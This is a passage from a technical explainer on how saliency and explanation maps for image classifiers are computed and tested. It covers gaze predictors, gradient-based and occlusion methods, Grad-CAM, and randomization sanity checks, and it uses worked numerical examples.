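where x is the image and Aₖ is the k-th activation map. Training chooses the weights w so that G is high where people looked. If the face map gets a weight of 3 and the grass map a weight of 0, the prediction follows faces and ignores grass.

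He and colleagues measured how strongly activation maps responded where people had looked. Their score is the number of standard deviations by which a map's value at fixated points exceeds its average over the picture. Before any training on gaze, the ten best maps in one middle layer averaged 3.46 on human heads and 2.40 on text. In the last layer, heads scored only 1.21 and text 1.10. When the researchers trained the last four layers as well as the readout on gaze, the last layer's score for heads rose to 3.38, but its score for text never rose above 1.38.

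They also trained copies of the network on the same images, either to predict gaze or to classify scenes. Training on gaze raised the last layer's score for heads from 1.21 to 2.51, while training on scenes lowered it to 0.47. So the features useful for predicting where people look were not the ones useful for classifying scenes.

A gaze predictor built on VGG-16 is trained only to match where people look, so it need not show what VGG-16 relies on. Once trained, G depends only on the image, so, like a conspicuity map, it cannot be used to distinguish the animal classifier from the tag classifier.

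### Where gaze predictors lose to contrast

On natural photographs, the learned predictors clearly beat the classical models, but they are less accurate than predictions based on other viewers' fixations. DeepGaze II scored 2.34 standard deviations on a standard benchmark, against 3.29 for those predictions. Object features do not fully explain where people look in every picture. In *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction*, Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues (2017) trained the same kind of readout on simple low-level features. DeepGaze II tended to do better on pictures with faces or text, but the low-level model predicted fixations better on about 10% of the images.

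He and colleagues then tried 80 artificial displays in which one item differs from the rest, for example in colour, orientation or curvature. The score is again in standard deviations, this time averaged over the odd item:

| Model | Type | Score on the odd item |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze II | Trained on gaze | 1.66 |
| SAM | Trained on gaze | 1.25 |
| DVA | Trained on gaze | 1.19 |
| Graph-based saliency | Classical | 2.57 |
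| Boolean map saliency | Classical | 3.65 |

The ranking is the reverse of the one on photographs. He et al. call this a complete failure of the deep models, but that is too strong, since all three still rated the odd item above average. The recognition network also contains information about the odd item. The ten best maps in a middle layer averaged 2.12 on it, but those in the last layer averaged only 0.38, and gaze training never brought them above 0.98. A likely reason is that the training photographs show everyday scenes full of faces, animals and cars, so the predictors had little chance to learn that a lone tilted bar attracts the eye.

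The displays came without eye-tracking data, so the experiment assumes that people would look at the odd item. *Noise Perturbation for Saliency Prediction with Psychophysical Synthetic Images* (Li, 2022) compared models with human saliency maps on 230 artificial images, and classical models again did better than deep networks.

### Why the two usually coincide

In ordinary photographs, what stands out and what matters tend to be in the same place. Objects have edges, colours and textures that set them off from the background. Murlidaran and Eckstein note that photographers also usually make the important person or object central and salient, which is why the researchers had to stage their own pictures.

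The task can separate what stands out from what matters, even when the image stays the same. In the photograph from the reserve, a tourist looking for wildlife would search the shadows for the ibex, while a ranger checking the tags would look at the post. An unusual image can also separate them, such as those in which Stoll and colleagues removed the colour from the objects. When the objects in a scene are nearly identical, there may be little except contrast to guide the eye. *Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements* uses pictures of near-identical turtles on a beach, and argues that findings about meaning from varied scenes may not apply to such images.

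The same overlap makes classifiers harder to study. On most holiday photographs, a network that relied only on animal shapes would seem to rely on whatever stands out. To test which it relies on, researchers need images where the conspicuous region and the informative region are in different places.

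## How is an explanation map computed, and how does image contrast get into it?

How well an explanation map distinguishes the animal classifier from the tag classifier depends on the formula used to compute it. The common methods measure different things about a network, and in most of them the brightness or edges of the photograph also affect the result.

In the formulas below, S(x) is again the class score, and xᵢ is one of the input numbers.

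### Slopes

The simplest explanation map is the gradient itself:

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Simonyan and colleagues reduced the three colour slopes at each pixel to one value by dropping their signs and keeping the largest. A high value means a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Without the signs, the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

A low value doesn't mean that the network could do without the pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

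f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this *saturation*. Similarly, making the tag slightly paler might not change the tag classifier's score, while removing the tag would reduce the score to zero.

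Gradient maps also look grainy, because the slopes vary a lot between neighbouring pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examines several methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. A high value then means that the score is sensitive to small changes in the pixel across these noisy copies.

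### From slopes to contributions

A second method multiplies each slope by the input:

Eᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains this product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show how it differs from the slope with a model of two investments, whose value after ten years is

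C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

Suppose someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The slope is larger for the second, where each extra dollar returns $10. The product is larger for the first, which supplies $105,000 of the final capital, compared with $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000.) Both answers are right, because the slopes show where the next dollar would earn most, while the products show how much of the final capital came from each investment.

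A high product for a pixel means that setting the pixel to zero would remove much of the score, provided that the score changes linearly as the pixel goes to zero. This condition fails when the score saturates. In the earlier example, the product is 2 × 0 = 0, which is as uninformative as the slope.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *Integrated Gradients* to solve this problem. The method starts from a *baseline* image x̄, usually a black one, and fades it gradually into the real image. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

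Eᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt.

In the saturated example, x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. In general, the values of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called *completeness*. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations along the path are enough to approximate the integral, and users can check the result by adding up the values.

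For a linear model, the slope is the weight wᵢ all along the path, so the value is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ). Adebayo and colleagues print w/2 in place of w, which must be an error, because the values would then add up to only half of the change in the score.

A high value means that the pixel receives a large share of the difference in score between the image and the baseline. How to divide that difference is partly a matter of choice. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, a rule from economics for sharing costs, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. An input can also be assigned zero even though the output depends on it. Integrated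 Gradients assigns zero to x₂, but setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their choice with axioms, meaning properties that any good method should have. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that only this method satisfies the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead prove uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. Even a correct proof shows only that the method follows from its axioms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) caution in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that such axioms may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

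### Sending the score back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the class score as a quantity to hand out. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron j then passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

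R(i←j) = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (sum of all contributions to j),

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j. Suppose a neuron with relevance 8 receives 6 from one input and −2 from another, a total of 4. The first input gets 8 × 6/4 = 12 and the second gets 8 × (−2)/4 = −4, which again adds up to 8. Repeating this down to the pixels gives the map. Positive values count as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it.

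The rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5.9, the total is 0.1, and the two inputs get 480 and −472. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small number to the magnitude of the denominator, but some relevance is lost. The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, weighted by two factors that add up to 1. In the first example, factors of 1 and 0 give the inputs 8 and 0, while factors of 2 and −1 give them 16 and −8. The amount of negative evidence in such a map therefore depends partly on the factors the user chooses.

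Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input if all the network's non-linearities are ReLUs and ε is negligible. In such networks, a high value from the ε-rule supports the same conclusion as a high value from gradient times input, and fails to support it in the same cases. Under other rules, a high value means only that the rule assigned the pixel a large share of the score.

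*Guided Backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), computes a gradient but changes what happens at each ReLU on the way back from the score to the pixels. It combines the condition used by the ordinary gradient with that of an older method, the deconvolutional network:

| Method | When a signal passes backwards through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image |
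| Deconvolutional network | The signal itself is positive |
| Guided Backpropagation | Both |

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) interprets a high value to mean that raising the pixel would strengthen neurons that are already active and that support the class. But raising it may also strengthen neurons that count against the class, and Guided Backpropagation discards their contributions. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the score is the first minus the second. The score is always zero, so x has no effect on it. For positive x, Guided Backpropagation keeps the first path, drops the second and gives x a value of 1. So a high value shows that a supporting path exists, but it doesn't show that the pixel affects the score.

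### Combining the activation maps

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at the last convolutional layer and combines that layer's activation maps A₁, A₂ and so on. The weight αₖ of each map is the slope of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. The result is

E = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

Suppose a horn filter has a weight of 2 and a grass filter has a weight of −1. At a location where they respond with 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The final ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only features that support the class, and because the maps localized objects less well without it, though better localization is not evidence of faithfulness.

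A high Grad-CAM value at a location means that the filters responding there support the class on average over the whole image, but the location itself may not matter. Suppose a single filter responds with 4 on the left of the image and 5 on the right, and the score depends only on the left response, with a slope of 1. The average slope is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the left 2.0 and the right 2.5, even though the network doesn't use the right side. This can happen in networks such as VGG-16, whose last layers can weight each position differently. It doesn't happen in networks that average each activation map before computing the score, because the slope is then the same at every position.

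### Covering up parts of the image

Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, tests the network directly. It covers a patch P, usually with a grey square, and records the drop in the score:

E(P) = S(x) − S(x with P covered).

The table for the ibex photograph is an occlusion map with two patches. Covering one of them, the tag, reduced one classifier's score from 6 to 0. A patch's value is the amount the score drops when the patch is replaced in this particular way, and a high value means that the network relies on the patch in that sense.

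The result depends on patch size. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject only when the patches were larger. Occlusion is also slow, because every patch requires a new run of the network. A 224 by 224 image takes 196 runs with non-overlapping 16 by 16 pixel patches, and 50,176 runs with single pixels. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, mention a more careful variant that averages over plausible replacements for each patch and takes about 70 minutes per image on VGG-16.

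Occlusion can also miss duplicated evidence. Suppose a photograph contains two red tags, and a classifier gives "ibex" a score of 6 if it detects at least one. Covering only one tag changes nothing, so occlusion assigns each a value of 0, but covering both lowers the score by 6. No pair of values can match all three tests, because the single-tag tests require both values to be 0 and the joint test requires them to add up to 6.

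Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, the ε-rule and single-pixel occlusion all agree on a linear model if the baseline is zero. On a nonlinear model, none of them guarantees that the values in every set of pixels add up to the effect of removing that set. In one of their tests, on a handwritten digit, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the score faster at first than removing those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the greater effect. Integrated Gradients was better than occlusion at finding pixels that matter together, but worse at finding pixels that matter individually.

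### Vision transformers

Many recent image classifiers are *vision transformers*, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and repeatedly mix information between them. In each layer, *attention weights* determine how much information each patch takes from each of the others. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion work on these networks unchanged, because they need only scores and slopes. Grad-CAM needs the patches' internal values arranged in a grid first. Attention rollout, a method made for transformers, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch's information could have reached the output. The attention weights are the same for every class, so a high value doesn't mean that the information supported the class in question. By 2025 researchers had also adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers,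 which gives a separate map for each class.

### Bright pixels and the meaning of zero

The most direct way for the image to enter an explanation map is multiplication by pixel values. Take a classifier that looks at two pixels with brightness a and b, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

f = 0.2a + 1.0b.

In the picture, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so the score is 0.28. Now suppose an engineer stores brightness as 1 minus the old value and adjusts the classifier to match. The pixels are now 0.1 and 0.9, and the classifier computes 1.2 − 0.2 × (new a) − 1.0 × (new b). The score is still 0.28, and both versions give the same score for every other picture.

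| Method | Pixel a | Pixel b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original code | 0.2 | 1.0 | b |
| Gradient, reversed code | −0.2 | −1.0 | b |
| Gradient times input, original code | 0.18 | 0.10 | a |
| Gradient times input, reversed code | −0.02 | −0.9 | b |

The ranking by gradient times input flips, even though the sizes of the slopes stay the same and the model treats the picture identically. It flips because the product compares each pixel with zero, and zero has changed from black to white. Turning pixel a black would lower the score by 0.18, and turning pixel b white would raise it by 0.9. Each value is correct for its own comparison, but a reader can't tell from the heat map alone which comparison it shows.

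Integrated Gradients at least makes the comparison explicit, and its values don't change if the user keeps a black baseline in both codes. But a black pixel then always gets zero, however much the network relies on it being black. If the animal classifier recognises an ibex by its dark horns, the blackest parts of the horns disappear from the map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image because it contains no objects. They note that an image of random noise would also qualify. They add that black may show edges more cleanly, but this isn't evidence that the map is more faithful to the network.

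Occlusion with a grey square has a similar bias, because the square changes far fewer pixel values when it covers a grey rock than when it covers a red tag.

A pixel value of zero often represents an average colour rather than black or white. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, subtracted the average from their training images. In such a network, gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from that average, which is a rough measure of how much the pixel stands out. If the gradients are equally large everywhere, a vivid red tag gets a higher value than a dull brown ibex.

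Researchers disagree on how much this matters. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the multiplication as a filter that doesn't depend on the model and that may reduce noise. Ancona and colleagues defend it because a contribution depends on how much of something is present as well as on its slope. They also admit that it is unclear how much of the maps' sharpness comes from the sharpness of the image. For handwritten digits on a black background coded as zero, every product outside the digit is zero, so the map shows the digit's shape for nearly any network, trained or not.

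### Edges from a single filter

Edges can appear in a map even without multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a very small network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

S(x) = sum over all positions of ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ),

where ∗ stands for sliding the filter w over the image. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it isn't. A pixel affects the score only through the nine filter positions that cover it, and only if their ReLUs are active. Away from the border, its slope is therefore

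∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = sum over k and m of aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ,

where k and m each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The weights are the same everywhere, so the slope depends only on which of the nine ReLUs are active. In an evenly coloured area they are all active or all inactive, and every pixel has the same slope. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the slope.

A row of six pixels makes this concrete. Let the score be the sum of ReLU(next pixel − this pixel + 0.5), and let the row be 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. There are five pairs of neighbours. Four of them give ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, and the pair at the step gives ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so the score is 2. Each pixel counts positively in the pair to its left and negatively in the pair to its right, if those pairs are active:

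| Pixel | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the two pixels at the step have a nonzero slope, apart from the first and last pixels, which have one because they each belong to only one pair. The gradient map is therefore an edge detector, even though the network has learned nothing.

The map is still correct about small changes. Raising the third pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, and raising the second pixel by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, because its effects on two pairs cancel. But the map is a poor guide to larger changes. If the second pixel drops from 1 to 0, the score rises from 2 to 2.5, although the pixel's slope was zero. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the map that the network relies only on the step.

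Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. The example depends on giving every position the same weight in the score. If each position had its own random weight, the slopes in an even area would differ, and the edge would be hard to see among them. This fits a result from Nie, Zhang and Patel's *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that the plain gradient looks like noise in a network with many random filters and random output weights. The derivation proves that a convolutional structure can produce edges by itself, but not that the edges in a trained network's gradient map arise this way.

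### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie and colleagues found a stronger effect in Guided Backpropagation. They proved that in an untrained network with one layer of random filters and a random output layer, the Guided Backpropagation map for every class approximates the input image if there are enough filters.

The reason is easiest to see with a two-pixel patch, (1, 0), and four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A filter is active if the sum of its pixel-by-pixel products with the patch is positive. The first two filters are active, and they add up to (2, 0), which is twice the patch. Active filters all match the patch to some degree, and the parts that don't match cancel in the sum.

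The ordinary gradient also uses only active filters, but it multiplies each by an output weight that may be negative. With weights of 1 and −1, the result is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights. In a random network with many filters, this removes about half of them without favouring any direction, so the rest still add up to the patch.

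Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a photograph of a cat. With 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient produced noise. The filters must be small, because recovering a small patch takes few filters. When the researchers instead connected 4,096 neurons to the whole image, Guided Backpropagation also produced noise.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial. Many filters in the first layer of VGG-16 respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and later layers remove more. The result is a clean drawing of the object's outlines and texture that hardly depends on the class, though viewers may easily take it for the features behind the decision. When Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, the maps differed far less for Guided Backpropagation than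 for the gradient. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed nearly the same.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the method is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This describes the random network better than the trained one, where the learned filters determine which patches remain in the map. The map can therefore show what the convolutional layers respond to, but not which of those responses led to the answer. If the animal classifier and the tag classifier shared all their convolutional layers and differed only in later layers, their maps would probably look almost alike. Adebayo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones.

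### Grad-CAM's coarse grid

Grad-CAM maps show no fine edges, because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 positions. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each position covers a square 16 pixels wide. Programs usually enlarge the map to fit the photograph by *interpolation*, which fills in the pixels between two positions with intermediate values. If one position has the value 8 and its neighbours have 0, the enlarged map fades from 8 to 0 over 16 pixels in each direction. This smooth shading makes the map look more detailed than the original 14 by 14 grid. A tag 10 pixels wide appears as a soft blob about 30 pixels across, which could cover the ibex's head if the animal stood nearby.

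The position of a blob is also less certain than it looks. Based on the filter sizes and strides, each position in that layer responds to a region of 196 by 196 pixels, so a strong response may depend on something well outside its 16-pixel square. Maps of vision transformers with patches of 16 by 16 pixels have an equally coarse grid, and each position can also contain information from the rest of the image.

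The image still shapes a Grad-CAM map, because the map combines the filters' responses to the image. Each filter has a single weight for the whole image, so all differences between locations in the map come from these responses. If a filter with a positive weight responds strongly to a vivid object, the map will highlight that object, whether or not the later layers use the response at that location.

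Selvaraju and colleagues restore the missing detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the Guided Backpropagation map, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they describe as important for predicting that class. The stripes may well be important, but the map is weak evidence for it, because Grad-CAM selected the cat's region and the stripes came from Guided Backpropagation, which draws nearly the same lines for any class.

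## Does an explanation map change when the model's learning is destroyed?

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers reduces its accuracy to chance. An explanation map that stays the same after this change cannot contain information about what the network learned.

A conspicuity map stays the same by construction when the model's learning is destroyed, and an explanation map may too if its formula makes little use of the network. To check this, researchers run a *randomization test*. They compute the map for the trained network, destroy the network's learning, then compute the map again and compare the two.

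For a linear classifier with score S = 3x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (3, −1), and the first input matters more. If randomizing the weights changes the score to S = 0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0.7), and the second input matters more. The gradient therefore passes the test, while an edge filter would fail because it gives the same output for both classifiers.

### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test and destroyed the learning in two ways. First, they randomized the weights layer by layer, starting at the top layer, which produces the class scores, and working down until the whole network was random. They computed a new map after each step. In a variant of this method, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

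"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3 for its tests on photographs and randomized the network in 17 steps. Inception v3 is a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper also used a small convolutional network and a network without convolutional layers, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

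The second way to destroy the learning was to shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The small networks were trained until they gave more than 95% of the training images their shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. It has learned nothing about how digits relate to their names, so a map that stays the same when the labels are shuffled cannot explain that relation.

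Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- The rank correlation of the absolute values is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, ignoring signs.
- The rank correlation of the signed values also takes into account whether each pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches of the two maps by their average, their variation and how far they vary together.
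- The HOG measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs to random noise. All four measures were about zero, so the measures do not give high values to every pair of maps.

The results differed sharply between methods:

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
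| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Digit still visible, signs altered |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. One of their examples was a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from that of the same network with completely random weights.

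The paper also compares the maps of three photographs with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Some of the maps look strikingly similar to that output. The most similar by SSIM came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed in the randomization tests. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this similarity can lead to confirmation bias. An edge drawing of a bird includes the beak, so a viewer who expects the network to use the beak will find it highlighted.

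A map's resemblance to an edge drawing is weak evidence against the method that produced it, because a faithful map would look the same if the network relied on outlines. It is stronger evidence if the map still looks like an edge drawing after the network's learning has been destroyed.

### Signs and black pixels

An Integrated Gradients map can look unchanged after the model's weights are randomized because the method multiplies the model's average slopes by the image, which stays the same. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a black baseline. If the average slopes for the two bright pixels are 1 and −1, the map is (0, 0, 0.9, −0.8). If random weights reverse the slopes, it is (0, 0, −0.9, 0.8). The absolute values are the same in both maps, so their rank correlation is 1, while the rank correlation of the signed values is −1. Over many random networks, the signed correlation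 averages about zero. On Inception v3, it fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues had randomized the top layers.

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, claimed that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the numerical similarity came from two choices in the analysis, one of which was to drop the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the correlation for Integrated Gradients on MNIST fell to 0.0.

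The other choice was to include black pixels. About 80% of an MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline these pixels get a score of exactly zero from any network. Two maps that share so many zeros correlate strongly whatever their other values are. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 even when they share zeros in only half their places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. They calculated that multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42 on average, so the remaining similarity comes from the image.

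The signs of Integrated Gradients' values clearly depend on the weights, which answers the charge that the method ignores the network. But this doesn't make the usual heat map safe to read. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative values separately, and they accept that people look at the pictures, not the numbers. They tested only one method on one set of images, and state that they have not shown such methods to be trustworthy. The 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues responded to the objection by measuring correlation both with and without signs.

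### Would an untrained network highlight the same thing?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit. A correct map for a trained network should also highlight the digit. The two maps could therefore be similar even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ImageNet may have the same problem, since many of its photographs show a single centred object. They call the choice of task a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison.

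They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. For the first task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On whole digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's.

In another task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. As with the animal classifier and the tag classifier, both networks received the same images but needed different parts of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one picture determined the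 label. The trained network's map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both.

So Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. This is consistent with the finding that it partly redraws the image, because the trained filters determine which parts are redrawn, and networks trained on different tasks can have quite different filters. The experiments don't overturn the earlier result for Inception v3, though. If an ordinary ImageNet network's map looks the same after complete randomization, a user cannot learn much about the network's training from the map. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye on example images, without the similarity measures used in the original test.

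The result can also depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that find objects and draw boxes around them, and reports that explanations for one of these networks, EfficientDet-D0, pass.

### Noise and intact layers

The test in the 2018 paper was meant to rule methods out, but researchers also began using it to rank them, assuming that a bigger change means a better map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes two arguments against this use.

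The first concerns noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical patches give 2.01/2.01 = 1, while unrelated patches give 0.01/2.01 ≈ 0.005. A method that ignored the network and the image and printed fresh random dots each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good performance may come from the noise.

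The second argument is about the layers left intact. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f doesn't either, whatever g is. A faithful map must give that pixel zero with both the trained g and a randomized one, so the two maps should resemble each other. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish and parts of a face and hat, while a lake and some grass stayed blank.

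Regions that strongly excite the lower layers also tend to keep dominating the output when random weights combine their responses. Suppose one group of filter responses is ten times as strong as another group of the same size. If the strong group's randomly weighted contribution is positive, the weak group's has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it.

Some networks' outputs hardly change when one layer is randomized. A ResNet has *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a map that stayed nearly the same was correct.

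Binder and colleagues developed both arguments to explain why the randomization results conflicted with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The test blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is almost the reverse of the 2018 results. But blurring removes edges and texture, which are the features that Guided Backpropagation maps show. An edge detector might also have done well, but the comparison didn't include one.

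The argument about intact layers weakens the results from the early steps of randomization, when most of the network is still trained. It can't explain why a map stays similar after the last step, when no trained layers are left. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but recommend using it only to check whether randomization affects the map at all.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to improve the test. They first changed the order, randomizing from the bottom layer up so that the early layers' strong responses are destroyed first. With either order, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after one layer was randomized. But with the new order, all the maps changed more, including those from Guided Backpropagation, and the methods differed less from one another.

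Averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise made the maps of gradient-based methods more similar before and after randomization, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while those of Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The effect on the comparison between methods was small. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

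Their other revision doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase after complete randomization:

q = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. The assumption is that an untrained network should give a more disordered map. By this score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, contrary to the 2018 result. No method was best on all four combinations of network and images.

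The entropy score ignores where values appear in a map because it is computed from a histogram. If the second map contained the same values as the first in a completely different arrangement, the score would still be zero. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is ideal. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 depending on the setting, and the entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74, so the repair helped only a little.

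The maps from all the methods tested changed to some extent, so every method passes by the yes-or-no standard. The apparent contradiction with Adebayo and colleagues depends largely on how much change a method must show to pass, and their 2018 paper set no threshold.

### Results on newer networks

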